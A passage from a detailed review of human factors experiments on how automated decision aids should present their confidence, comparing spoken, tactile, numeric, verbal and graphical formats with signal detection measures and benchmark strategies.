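When pilots heard the numbers, neither alert channel had a higher d′ on average, but channel interacted significantly with whether alerts were binary or graded (F = 15.92, p < 0.01). Binary spoken alerts were particularly harmful, and graded spoken alerts were less so. When pilots saw the numbers, there was no effect of channel and no interaction. Neither theory obviously predicts the interaction for heard numbers, since both spoken versions use the voice and the graded one adds a second message. That result would need replication before a designer relied on it.

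Across experiments, spoken alerts led to especially poor detection when the other task was also spoken, compared with when it was tracking. A voice may therefore suit a screener who works in silence better than one who is also listening to a radio.

Colcombe does not report c, which measures how readily people answer "conflict", for any of the four experiments. The omission matters because a voice could affect this. Colcombe cites an experiment by Helmick-Rich and colleagues (2004) in which people were less likely to comply with a visual cue than with an auditory one.

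### A design that would separate sense from code

An experimenter could separate the effect of the sense from that of the code by having some participants hear "likely threat" and others read it. Comparing the printed words with an amber light would then show the effect of the code within vision, and comparing the spoken words with a graded tone would show it within hearing.

A comparison of printed and spoken confidence messages needs a separate control for duration. In one version, the printed words would disappear after the time it takes to say them. In another, they would stay on the screen, and participants in the spoken condition could press a key to replay the message. If the printed words did better only when they stayed on the screen, the benefit would come from being able to look again.

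Every channel would also need a version that gives the aid's verdict without its confidence, to measure how much the confidence adds. The aid's verdicts and confidence levels would have to be the same in all conditions. Before starting, participants would state the probability they think each word, colour or tone stands for, to reveal any misreadings.

Such an experiment would need more people than the experiments with 12 pilots. If each person completed 200 trials with each display, it would need about 30 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 in d′, the amount lost by misreading the display in the earlier baggage example. Testing whether showing confidence raises d′ by 0.16 more in one channel than in another would take about 60 people. Both figures leave out differences in how people respond to the displays, so the real requirement would be higher.

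### Spoken cues before a brief target

Cinel, Fernandez-Vargas and colleagues, in *Enhancing performance with multisensory cues in a realistic target discrimination task*, studied how best to give spoken advice to someone making a rapid visual decision. Participants saw a picture of a dim corridor where a uniformed figure appeared for a quarter of a second, and they decided whether the figure wore a helmet or a cap. In some blocks, a voice first said "left" or "right" to indicate where the figure would appear. In others, an animated face on the screen spoke the word. Other blocks had no cue or showed a silent, motionless face.

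The cues gave the target's location and were always correct. They included no confidence level and no advice about whether the figure wore a helmet or a cap. The experiment therefore tests how quickly people can use a spoken message, but not how they weigh an uncertain one.

Among the 28 people in the analysis, accuracy was 86.2% with no cue, 87.1% with the voice alone and 88.5% with the speaking face. Only the speaking face was significantly better than no cue. Cinel and colleagues measured accuracy and reaction time, not d′ or c. If participants favoured neither answer, the gain from 86.2% to 88.5% corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 2.2 to 2.4.

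The benefit depended on whether the cue began 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds before the target. Compared with no cue, the speaking face improved accuracy at 700 milliseconds and speed at 900, but neither at 500. The voice alone did not help at 500 milliseconds either, and responses were slower than with the speaking face. Cinel and colleagues think 500 milliseconds was not always enough time to process the word and react to it.

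The evidence for this is stronger for speed than for accuracy, because the cues' effect on reaction time changed significantly with the interval and their effect on accuracy did not. A small gain in accuracy at 500 milliseconds therefore remains possible. A phrase such as "threat, eighty per cent sure" takes longer to say than "left", so it would probably need a longer interval.

The spoken words also had an unintended effect. Participants pressed the left or right mouse button to report a helmet or a cap, and they were 40 milliseconds faster and about 4 percentage points more accurate when the spoken word matched the side of the correct button. Part of the accuracy difference came from the figure's position, which produced a gap of about 3 points without a spoken cue, but position alone had almost no effect on speed. Experiments on spoken confidence should therefore avoid words that also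 describe the response buttons.

### Vibration and peripheral displays

The studies of tactile and peripheral displays do not report d′ or c, and the best-known tactile comparison graded the severity of a danger instead of the aid's confidence. In *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004), Lee, Hoffman and Hayes had 40 people drive a simulator while using a spoken email system. When the car ahead braked, half the drivers felt a warning as a vibration in the seat and half heard it, and both groups also saw an icon on the dashboard.

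As the danger increased, the graded warning vibrated faster and more intensely or sounded louder. The single-stage warning came on only when the car ahead braked severely. Lee and colleagues call the graded version an example of a likelihood alarm, but severity differs from confidence. A system can detect gentle braking with high confidence, or hard braking with low confidence.

Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of channel on driving. Five drivers in each group of 20 crashed, but with groups that small, the true crash rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points. When the car ahead braked but no response was needed, drivers braked anyway in 15 of 276 cases in the sound group and 6 of 280 in the vibration group. Vibration may lead to less unnecessary braking, but the single-stage warning stayed off in many of these cases, and Lee and colleagues found no significant effect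 of channel on response type.

Sensitivity would have been hard to calculate from this experiment. About seven of each driver's 21 braking events required a response, and only one of those was severe, so each driver's hit rate for severe braking could only be 0% or 100%. Measuring d′ and c would take many real dangers per driver, which would make the drive less realistic.

The displays differed more clearly in drivers' preferences. In a second experiment, people used all four combinations of channel (sound or vibration) and grading (graded or single-stage), then ranked them. They trusted the graded vibration more than the graded sound and found the single-stage sound more annoying than either vibration. Lee and colleagues report 20 participants, but the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that only 16 contributed to the rankings.

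Sklar and Sarter (1999), whom Lee and colleagues cite, tested tactile alerts for changes in cockpit automation mode. Pilots detected 83% of the changes with visual alerts and all of them with tactile alerts. This is good evidence that touch can get a busy pilot's attention, but detection rates alone do not give d′ or c.

Kunze and colleagues (2019) came closer to a confidence display by showing drivers how uncertain a simulated automated car was. They measured trust, workload and how well drivers took over from the automation, so their results do not show whether the display changed sensitivity or response bias.

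## Numbers, odds and words in a colour-dominance task

To test format alone, an experimenter has to change only how the display expresses the aid's confidence and keep the aid, the sensory channel and the timing the same. Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley came closest with the orange-or-blue task introduced earlier. They tested whether people decide better when a number accompanies the aid's verdict in 2017, and whether the format of that information matters in 2019.

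The images were 256 by 256 pixels. In an orange-dominant image, each pixel had a 52% chance of being orange and a 48% chance of being blue, and blue-dominant images reversed these figures. Participants started each trial with a key press and looked at a fixation screen for one second. The aid's report then appeared for one second, followed by the image, which stayed on screen until they answered. They then saw a message showing whether they were right. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. On trials without the aid, a neutral message replaced its report, so the timing was the same.

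### A number beside the verdict

Bartlett and McCarley ran the 2017 experiments with three separate groups of adults recruited from Flinders University in South Australia. The first group saw a display with a verdict and a raw signal value, such as "Orange 2.14". The second group saw only the verdict. The third group saw the same display as the first and also gained or lost points for each answer.

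| Aid's display | People analysed | Gain in d′ from the aid (95% interval) | Difference in c between the aid's two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and raw value | 36 | 0.48 (0.20 to 0.75) | 1.26 |
| Verdict only | 36 | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.76) | 1.33 |
| Verdict and raw value, with points | 36 | 0.58 (0.33 to 0.83) | 1.27 |

The aid improved sensitivity (d′) by about half a unit in all three groups, whether or not the display included a value. The last column shows how much more participants leaned towards "orange" after an "orange" verdict from the aid than after a "blue" one. This shift in bias was also nearly the same in every group.

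The similar gains do not establish that the two displays are equally helpful. The gain was 0.07 larger with the plain verdict, but the 95% interval runs from an advantage of 0.41 for the plain verdict to an advantage of 0.27 for the verdict with a value. Bartlett and McCarley also compared people from different experiments, whom they had not randomly assigned to the two displays. The groups came from the same university and were about equally good at the task without the aid, so a large hidden difference between them is unlikely, but a small one could mask a modest benefit of adding the value.

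### What the aid made possible

Bartlett and McCarley also calculated how well each participant could have done by combining their own judgement with the aid's in various ways. Suppose a person working alone has a d′ of 1.5 and is right 77% of the time, and the aid has a d′ of 3. In the formulas below, d′h is the human's sensitivity and d′a is the aid's.

The best strategy is optimal weighting, in which the person multiplies each source's evidence by that source's sensitivity and adds the results. This is the same as adding log odds. The two possible totals, for orange and for blue, then have means that are d′h² + d′a² apart, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

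d′ = √(d′h² + d′a²)

which is 3.35 in the example. The archived manuscript prints this formula without the squares. That version would give 2.12, which is less than the aid achieves alone. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the correct form.

With uniform weighting, the person gives both sources equal weight even though the aid is better. The means are then d′h + d′a apart and the standard deviation is √2, so

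d′ = (d′h + d′a)/√2

which is 3.18 in the example. Both strategies require the aid to share its evidence, as it did when it displayed a raw value.

The other benchmarks need only the aid's verdict. A person who follows the best-decides strategy knows which of the two is more sensitive and always uses that one's answer:

d′ = max(d′h, d′a)

Here this means copying the aid, for a d′ of 3.0.

Under the no/no rule, the joint answer is "blue" only if the human and the aid both choose blue, so a single vote for orange is enough for "orange". Treating orange as the signal, the joint hit rate is

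H = 1 − (1 − Hh)(1 − Ha)

and the false-alarm rate has the same form. The yes/yes rule is the mirror image, requiring both to choose orange for an "orange" answer, and it gives the same d′. In the example, the no/no rule produces 98.5% hits and 27.8% false alarms, for a d′ of about 2.75.

In probability matching, the person adopts the aid's answer on a share of trials equal to the aid's reliability, R, and otherwise uses their own:

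H = R × Ha + (1 − R) × Hh

The false-alarm rate has the same form. With R at 0.93, the hit rate is 92.2% and the false-alarm rate is 7.8%, giving a d′ of 2.84. The coin-flip strategy is the same except that the person follows the aid in half of all disagreements, so H = (Hh + Ha)/2 and d′ is only 2.10.

Comparing these strategies by d′ alone can be misleading. The no/no and coin-flip strategies are both right 85.3% of the time in the example, because both settle disagreements correctly half the time. The no/no strategy's d′ is nevertheless 0.65 higher, because the strategy leans heavily towards "orange" and the formula for d′ compensates for that lean.

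In the last benchmark, the contingent criterion strategy, the person makes the best possible use of the verdict alone by moving the criterion the ideal amount after each verdict. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give a d′ of 3.08. Meyer and Kuchar's shortcut, √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3 × d′h × d′a), gives 3.15. The shortcut slightly overestimates d′ when the human and the aid differ this much in sensitivity. For example, with sensitivities of 1 and 2, it gives 2.10, while their full calculation gives 2.06.

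### How participants compared with the benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley's participants were better at the task than the person in the example. Their results imply a mean d′ of about 2.3 without the aid and 2.8 with it. (Calculating d′ from the average hit and false-alarm rates gives lower values, because d′ does not rise in proportion to either rate.) The last column below shows the average d′ that participants in all three experiments would have reached with each strategy.

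| Strategy | d′ in the example | Predicted d′ for the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.35 | 3.8 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.18 | 3.7 |
| Best use of the verdict alone | 3.08 | 3.5 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | 3.1 |
| Probability matching | 2.84 | 2.9 |
| No/no or yes/yes | 2.75 | 3.3 |
| Coin flip | 2.10 | 2.5 |
| Participants' actual result | – | 2.8 |

The participants would have done better by copying the aid. On average, they were right on about 84% of images when working alone and 90% with help, while the aid was right on 93%. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations show that if people give too little weight to an aid that is better than they are, the combination can perform worse than the aid alone.

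Participants' bias also shifted towards the aid's verdict by only about half as much as it should have. In a model that Bartlett and McCarley fitted to the data, mean bias (c) was −0.54 after an "orange" verdict from the aid and +0.60 after a "blue" one, with negative values favouring "orange". The ideal values for using the verdict alone were −1.19 and +1.19.

Probability matching predicts the participants' sensitivity well, but they were probably not using that strategy. Someone who adopted the aid's answer 93% of the time would have had a c of about −2 after an "orange" verdict, a much more extreme bias than the participants showed. They must have overruled the aid much more often than probability matching predicts and reached a similar d′ with a different strategy.

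Bartlett and McCarley could not determine what that route was, because two models fitted almost equally well. In one, participants moved their criterion in the right direction but too little. In the other, each participant deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. The deference model fitted best when those shares were spread evenly from never to always, which would suggest that participants had no common tendency. Bartlett and McCarley thought this less plausible than a shared habit of moving the criterion too little, an account that *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) later tested.

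They also concluded that participants had ignored the aid's graded values entirely. The comparison of averages cannot support so strong a conclusion, because an experiment of this size could not detect the small gain from making slight use of the values.

A more direct test would be whether people agree with the aid more often when its value is high. The analysis would have to treat orange and blue images separately, because the aid is more often right when its value is high, so even participants who ignored the value would agree with the aid more often in those cases. If agreement within each colour did not change with the value, that would be good evidence that participants had ignored it.

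### How much the value could have added

The person in the example would reach a d′ of 3.35 by using the aid's value perfectly, compared with 3.08 by using only its verdict perfectly. With a neutral criterion, those d′ values give 95.3% and 93.8% correct answers. For the actual participants, the difference is about 0.3 in d′, or roughly one extra correct answer in 100.

The benefit is small because the confidence of a 93% reliable aid is usually very high. The next table converts some of the aid's raw values into odds and percentages, using the distributions that Bartlett and McCarley programmed. Because orange and blue images were equally common, the odds that the verdict was right equal the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the aid's evidence is under one colour than the other.

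| Raw value | Odds that the verdict is right | Confidence | Trials with this value or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 6% |
| 0.46 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 12% |
| 0.73 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 21% |
| 1.00 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 1.53 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 51% |
| 2.14 | About 600 to 1 | 99.8% | 74% |

About half of the aid's reports give a confidence above 99%, and accepting the verdict on those trials is nearly always the right choice. A confidence of 99.8% rather than 99% hardly changes the best response. The confidence value matters mostly on the one trial in eight where it is below 80%.

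Users can benefit from those trials without difficult arithmetic. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that users who disagree with the aid follow it when its value is high and overrule it otherwise. The person in the example is right 77% of the time alone, so a sensible cutoff is the point where the aid's confidence is 77%, at a raw value of 0.41. Following the aid above that cutoff and ignoring it below means judging independently on about 11% of trials. This gives a d′ of 3.23, which is higher than even a perfect user can achieve with the verdict alone.

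This makes it harder to blame the participants' poor results on the mathematics. Bartlett and McCarley similarly argue that participants may not have known how sensitive each source was, which they needed to set the ideal weights, but that equal weights would have given them nearly the same d′ (3.7 instead of 3.8). They suggest that participants may have avoided the effort of reading and remembering the value on each trial.

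The rewards give this explanation some support. In the experiment with points, each answer gained or lost 5 points. Over the 100 aided trials, an average participant who used the verdict perfectly would have earned about 460 points, and one who also used the value perfectly would have earned about 471. All participants received 10 Australian dollars, so the extra points would have brought them no extra money. A participant could reasonably decide that using the value was not worth the effort.

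However, a better format could raise d′ by more than 0.3, which is only the difference between two perfect users. The participants' total shortfall was about 1.0, of which about 0.7 came from poor use of the verdict. A clear statement such as "99% sure" could recover some of that 0.7 if it persuaded people to stop overruling the aid when the aid was almost certainly right.

### The same confidence in five formats

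The unexplained scale of the raw value was a plausible cause, because participants had little feedback to learn it from. Across 150 aided trials, including practice, a participant would typically see about 19 values of 0.46 or lower, and only about six of those would accompany a wrong verdict.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, therefore used the same kind of task and a 93% reliable aid to compare several formats. In the first two experiments, the aid showed its signal strength as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it used either words alone or words with a spatial display. These experiments are one of the studies in Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), so the thesis is not an independent replication.

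Participants again did better with the aid than without it, but their performance matched some of the least efficient benchmark models. Performance was similar across formats, and translating the raw value into a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating did not bring people close to the ideal. This suggests that the unfamiliar scale was not the main obstacle in 2017, since these formats should have largely removed that problem.

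Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changes of format are "unlikely to dramatically improve" the use of such aids. This more cautious claim fits the evidence better than the "no effect" in their title. Their abstract describes performance as similar but does not estimate how much the formats could differ. Judging by the 2017 experiments, a study that gave each format to a separate group of 36 people would usually miss a difference in d′ smaller than about 0.5. The difference between a perfect user of the value and a perfect user of the verdict is only 0.3.

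Much smaller differences would still interest a designer. In the baggage example, misreading the display reduced d′ by 0.16. With a separate group for each format, an experimenter would need roughly 340 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If everyone used both formats for 100 trials each, about 70 people would be enough, or somewhat more if people differ in which format suits them. Combining two experiments of equal size reduces the smallest detectable difference by only about 30%.

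Two formats could also lead to similar sensitivity while people leaned towards the aid's verdict by different amounts. In the worked example, probability matching and the no/no rule give almost the same d′ (2.84 and 2.75), but the no/no rule strongly favours "orange" while probability matching favours neither colour overall. Checking for a difference in bias between formats would require comparing c after each verdict, as Bartlett and McCarley did in 2017.

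### Whether numbers beat words

The 2019 experiments did not directly compare numbers with words. The first two used raw values, likelihood ratios and confidence ratings, and only the third used words. Any claim that words work as well as numbers therefore relies on comparing people from different experiments, a weakness shared by the 2017 comparison between graded and binary displays. A difference in skill or motivation between the groups could hide an effect of format or create a false one.

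The spatial display raises a similar problem because it appeared together with words. The third experiment therefore tested whether adding a spatial element to words helps, not whether a position on a scale works better than words or a percentage. Every aided condition that Bartlett and McCarley describe included some expression of confidence, so a tie between formats could mean that all helped equally or that none did. A group that saw only the verdict would have distinguished these possibilities.

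In theory, numbers and words should produce similar results. Words are less precise than numbers, but the lost detail matters little if people understand the words. Suppose an aid used one word for confidence below 80%, another for 80% to 99% and another for anything higher. If the person in the example knew exactly how reliable each word was, they could reach a d′ of 3.31, compared with 3.35 from full use of the exact value and 3.08 from the verdict alone. Three words would therefore preserve most of the benefit of displaying confidence.

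With words, misreading is a more serious risk than loss of detail, but likelihood ratios can mislead people too. A newcomer may not realise that 20 to 1 means 95% confidence and 99 to 1 means 99%, and may think the second report is about five times as trustworthy.

The most useful format may also depend on a person's strategy. Percentages suit someone who follows the aid only when its confidence is higher than their own usual accuracy, because they can compare the two directly. Raw values suit someone who adds up evidence, because multiplying this aid's value by 3 gives its log odds. If most people do neither, changing the format will make little difference until training or incentives change how they use the aid.

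### Other tasks, aids and users

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* applied the same kind of benchmarks to baggage screening and again found that people used the aid poorly. The inefficiency is therefore not limited to coloured dots. But that aid gave only a verdict, so the experiments do not show whether the formats would also perform about equally well in that task.

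Reliability could matter more than format. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell the colours apart, while the 60% aid did not. Bartlett's thesis explains that people came closer to ideal performance as reliability fell only because the ideal strategy came closer to ignoring the aid. For the person in the example, even perfect use of a 60% reliable aid would raise d′ by only about 0.08, so no format could help much.

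An aid of intermediate reliability would give a better test. With an 85% reliable aid, about 31% of reports would show confidence below 80%, compared with 12% for the 93% aid. The person in the example would be right 90.0% of the time if they used the graded report perfectly, compared with 87.7% if they used the verdict perfectly. The possible benefit is still modest, but weak reports would come up often enough for people to notice them and learn how to respond.

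The shortfall also depends on the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. In *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), which tested 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The 93% aid may therefore have produced a larger shortfall than a less reliable one would, even though its confidence value could add little to its verdict.

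Finally, the participants in the 2017 study were mostly young adults who used the aid for less than an hour. Professionals who worked with the same aid for months would see many more of its weak reports and mistakes, and might learn what a raw value means without being given a percentage. They may also know their own accuracy better, which would help them decide when to overrule the aid. Experience could therefore make graded reports more useful and the choice of format less important.

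## Probability formats and choice of statistic in other aided decisions

The colour task gave little sign that people decide better with one format than another. Researchers have found larger effects of presentation in other aided decisions, but many changed the report's content as well as its format. Rewriting "80% sure" as "4 to 1" changes only the format, whereas replacing the share of threats that an aid catches with the share of its alarms that are right changes the content, because the two figures measure different things. Unlike a change of format, a change of content can help even an ideal user.

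### What a hit rate leaves out

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared different statistics about the same aid, all expressed as percentages. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while looking for a person in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise gave no signal. Each student worked with two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time.

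The table shows how the less reliable detector would perform on 100 trials.

| Detector | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 26 | 22 | 48 |
| Silent | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The first column gives the hit rate, which is 26 of 30 threats, or 87%. But someone who has just heard an alarm doesn't know which column they are in. They need the first row, where 26 of 48 alarms are right, or 54%. The correct-rejection rate is 48 of 70 cases without a threat, or 69%, while silence is right in 48 of 52 cases, or 92%. The row figures, 54% and 92%, are the detector's predictive values.

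Converting a hit rate into a predictive value requires knowing how common threats are. Du and colleagues did not give participants that figure, so anyone who saw only the hit and correct-rejection rates had to estimate it and then do a difficult calculation.

One group learned the detector's overall reliability, another its predictive values and a third its hit and correct-rejection rates. The experimenters taught participants how to calculate their assigned statistic, told them its values before the task and kept those values on the screen throughout. Each value described a whole block of 50 trials, not a particular set of photographs. But the predictive values still worked like a simple form of automation confidence, because one applied when there was an alarm and the other when there was none.

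| Measure | Overall reliability | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *74% reliable detector* | | | |
| Silences accepted without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Detection accuracy | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Total score (maximum 15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| *90% reliable detector* | | | |
| Silences accepted without checking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Detection accuracy | 90% | 91% | 90% |
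| Total score (maximum 15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

Participants who saw the predictive values relied on the detector's silence more than the other groups did. Total scores were significantly lower with the hit and correct-rejection rates than with either of the other statistics, which did not differ significantly from each other. With the less reliable detector, the group with predictive values scored 1.04 points more than the group with hit and correct-rejection rates, and 0.98 of those points came from the tracking task. Participants who knew that the detector's silence was usually correct spent less time checking photographs.

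Du and colleagues describe 84% reliance as close to an optimum of 92%, reasoning that an operator needs to check only the 8% of silent trials that hide a threat. But all silent trials look alike to the operator, so the best policy is to check either all of them or none, depending on the points at stake. Checking a silent trial gained at most 5 points if there was a threat, or about 0.4 points on average, and took time away from a tracking task worth up to 10. High reliance was therefore probably sensible because of the scoring, not because it nearly matched the predictive value.

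The choice of statistic did not significantly affect detection accuracy. Du and colleagues did not report sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c), and the standard errors suggest that the experiment would usually have missed a difference in accuracy smaller than about 4 percentage points with the better detector and 8 with the worse one. Four points at 90% accuracy correspond to about 0.5 in d′, a large effect for a display. Accuracy also depended mainly on whether participants opened the photographs, in which nothing but the threat itself resembled a threat. The experiment is good evidence that the right statistic helps people divide their attention, but it provides little evidence about how they combine an aid's report with an ambiguous image.

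The choice of statistic still matters in baggage screening. When threats are rare, displaying the aid's hit rate beside each alarm would mislead screeners, whether the rate appeared as a percentage, odds or a word.

### Percentages and frequencies

A display could also give the less reliable detector's predictive value as a frequency, "26 of 48 alarms are right". People often reason better about probabilities in this form, and Du and colleagues suggested testing it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, compared predictive values with a frequency format and tested people who received no figures in advance. People with likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people without it, but Schuler mentions no advantage for frequencies in the summary of results. All participants could learn from feedback after each trial, which would reduce any effect of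 the format over time.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that frequencies had a stronger effect on how people used an AI's advice. They asked 50 people untrained in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 photographs of skin, three of which showed melanoma. Participants answered "cancer" or "benign" and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer and rating. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs. Each participant saw one of four displays.

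| Display | Example for one photograph |
|---|---|
| No confidence | The AI's answer only |
| Raw probability | Confidence of 82 |
| Calibrated probability | Confidence of 72 |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign |

Calibration adjusts an AI's stated confidence to match how often it is right, so it changes the number shown but keeps the same format. Showing calibrated rather than raw probabilities made no clear difference, perhaps because the two differed by only about 8 points on average.

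The step from calibrated probability to frequency is closer to a pure change of format, but the frequency display adds a second figure. Cao and colleagues calculated that figure by applying the confidence twice, so 72% of 72 becomes 51. Confidence levels of 90% and 60% would give second figures of 81 and 36, so a 30-point difference in confidence becomes a 45-point difference in the last number people read. People may have responded to that larger difference rather than to the frequency format.

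Participants initially disagreed with the AI in 375 cases and switched to its answer in 53% of them. They were more likely to switch when the AI was more confident, but only with the frequency display (p < 0.001). With the other three displays, switching had almost no relationship to the AI's confidence (p > 0.6 for each). This contrast is large, but only about a dozen people saw each display, and the analysis treated several answers from the same person as independent.

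Across all four displays, participants' accuracy rose from 53% before the AI's advice to 67% after it, compared with 80% for the AI alone. The published error counts imply that d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.1 and that c moved from −0.44 to −0.19, where negative values favour "cancer". These pooled figures show that the advice helped, but not whether the frequency format added to the benefit. When the AI was wrong and participants had initially been right, they switched to the wrong answer in 57% of cases with the frequency display and 44% with no confidence display, but the four displays did not differ significantly on this measure.

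The photographs used gave participants little chance to benefit from the AI's confidence. Its raw confidence averaged 88% overall and was 94%, 82% and 64% on its three mistakes. The mistake at 94% was a melanoma that the AI called benign, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer before seeing the advice. Anyone who responded strongly to the AI's confidence was more likely to abandon a correct answer on that photograph.

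Cao and colleagues also measured changes in participants' own confidence. When a participant and the AI initially made the same mistake, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points with no confidence display and 10 with raw probability, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency display. Lower confidence in a wrong answer is desirable, but the answer was still wrong. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from 64 such cases, 44 of which involved a single photograph.

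The other significant comparison covered cases where participants first disagreed with the AI and ended up with the right answer. Their confidence fell by about 13 points with calibrated probability, but rose by about 1 point both with frequencies and when the display gave no confidence. The frequency display may only have avoided a harm that the percentage caused here.

### Words and the probabilities people give them

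Another problem with words is that people attach different probabilities to the same phrase. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) asked people how well terms such as "doubtful" and "likely" described probabilities shown as areas on a spinner. The meanings differed widely between people, but each person's judgments were fairly consistent.

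Such differences could affect bias much more than accuracy, as in the earlier example of a screener who took 80% confidence for 65%. If the same aid reported "likely threat" or "likely clear", one such screener might take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. They would be right on 81% and 84% of bags, but the first would accept about 32% of the aid's wrong verdicts and the second about 76%.

Defining a probability phrase numerically helps if people see the definition as they read the phrase. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on phrases for which the US intelligence community has official numerical ranges. Interpretations of the phrase alone matched the official range 32% of the time on average. Adding the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%. Interpretations did not improve substantially when people had to click to open a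 table of definitions or move the mouse over the phrase to see the range.

Experimenters can go further by having people learn each definition before they start, as the vehicle experiment described earlier did with two labels. This should remove most of the disagreement about meaning, provided people remember the definitions. But the words then become a code for two known percentages, so finding that trained words work as well as numbers wouldn't show that untrained words do.

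Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) compared words, numbers and pictures more directly in *Displaying Uncertainty*. In three experiments, participants bought stocks in a simulated market using displays that showed how likely each stock was to be profitable. The displays used phrases, numbers, blurred or coloured icons, or combinations of these. The researchers also varied specificity, the number of steps in the probability scale. Format made little difference to performance, but participants did better with more specific information.

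Specificity is part of a display's content, since a scale needs enough steps to separate a 70% chance from an 80% chance. The result therefore agrees with the colour task, in which changing the code also had little effect. In a fourth experiment, participants described which probabilities they thought each display represented, and their answers were similar across formats and people. This seems to conflict with Wallsten and colleagues' finding of large individual differences. One possible explanation is that people can interpret an unfamiliar phrase or icon more easily when they see it as one step in an ordered set.

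In the stock task, the displayed probability was the main evidence because participants had no ambiguous image to judge. A screener must also search the bag while remembering the report, and decide how much weight to give the report. One format could therefore be harder for a screener to use than another, even if people understand both equally well when they have nothing else to judge.

### A report inside or beside the task display

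A designer could place the aid's report on the image itself or next to it. According to the proximity compatibility principle, people combine two pieces of information more easily when the pieces are close together or belong to the same object. In an experiment by Yamani and McCarley (2018), participants quickly judged whether a vertical bar was short or long. An aid recommended an answer by changing the colour of either that bar or a second, horizontal bar.

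Zinn, Yamani and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data in *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance*. They summarise the original result as comparable performance with the two displays, depending on task difficulty, which contradicts the prediction that the integrated display would be better. However, the aid used only two colours and gave no degree of certainty, so the experiment tested where to put a verdict. People might still find a graded report easier to use in one place than in the other.

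In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett used a similar task with 56 students and an aid that was right 95% of the time. They added a horizontal line midway between the average lengths of the short and long bars. The colour of the bar showed the aid's advice in one condition, and the colour of the line showed it in another.

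| Display | d′ |
|---|---|
| Bar only | 1.73 |
| Bar and line | 1.81 |
| Bar coloured by the aid | 1.96 |
| Bar, and line coloured by the aid | 2.14 |

Only the difference between the first and last rows had strong support. The evidence for a difference between the two aided displays was inconclusive. Those displays also differed in content, because the line showed participants where to put their criterion when the two lengths were equally common. The line didn't reduce bias. When long bars were rare, c (positive values indicate a bias towards "short") was about 0.57 and differed little between displays.

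Timing may have hidden some of the benefit. The aid's colour appeared after a random delay averaging 676 milliseconds, while participants answered in about 460 milliseconds on average when long bars were rare and 740 when the two lengths were equally common. They must often have answered before the colour appeared, which would help explain why their d′ was far below the roughly 3.3 they could have reached by waiting and copying the aid.

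Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in which participants used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid's predictive value appeared as a pie chart or a random mesh, in either an integrated or a separate display. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and had higher sensitivity with the integrated display than with the separate one, and with the mesh than with the pie chart.

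This finding is more direct evidence than the skin cancer study that format can matter, because the displays expressed the same kind of statistic in different ways and the researchers measured sensitivity. It also suggests that the ties in the colour task may not generalise. However, the finding concerned two kinds of picture, so it doesn't imply that percentages, odds and words would differ in the same way.

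A graphical display may not help. Du and colleagues cite a simulated sonar experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and McCarley (2017), in which rings showed how likely each signal was to come from a target. The rings did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

### Confident accusations

People may also respond differently to the same confidence depending on which answer it supports. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. For each account, a fictitious AI gave its judgement on a slider from −50 for a confident "deceptive" to +50 for a confident "truthful". Participants answered on a similar slider. They learned that the AI was 54% or 89% accurate, depending on their group.

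When the AI judged an account deceptive, participants placed their own sliders an average of 19 points closer to "truthful". When it judged an account truthful, they moved only about 5 points towards "deceptive". The more confident the AI was that an account was deceptive, the further participants' ratings were from its own.

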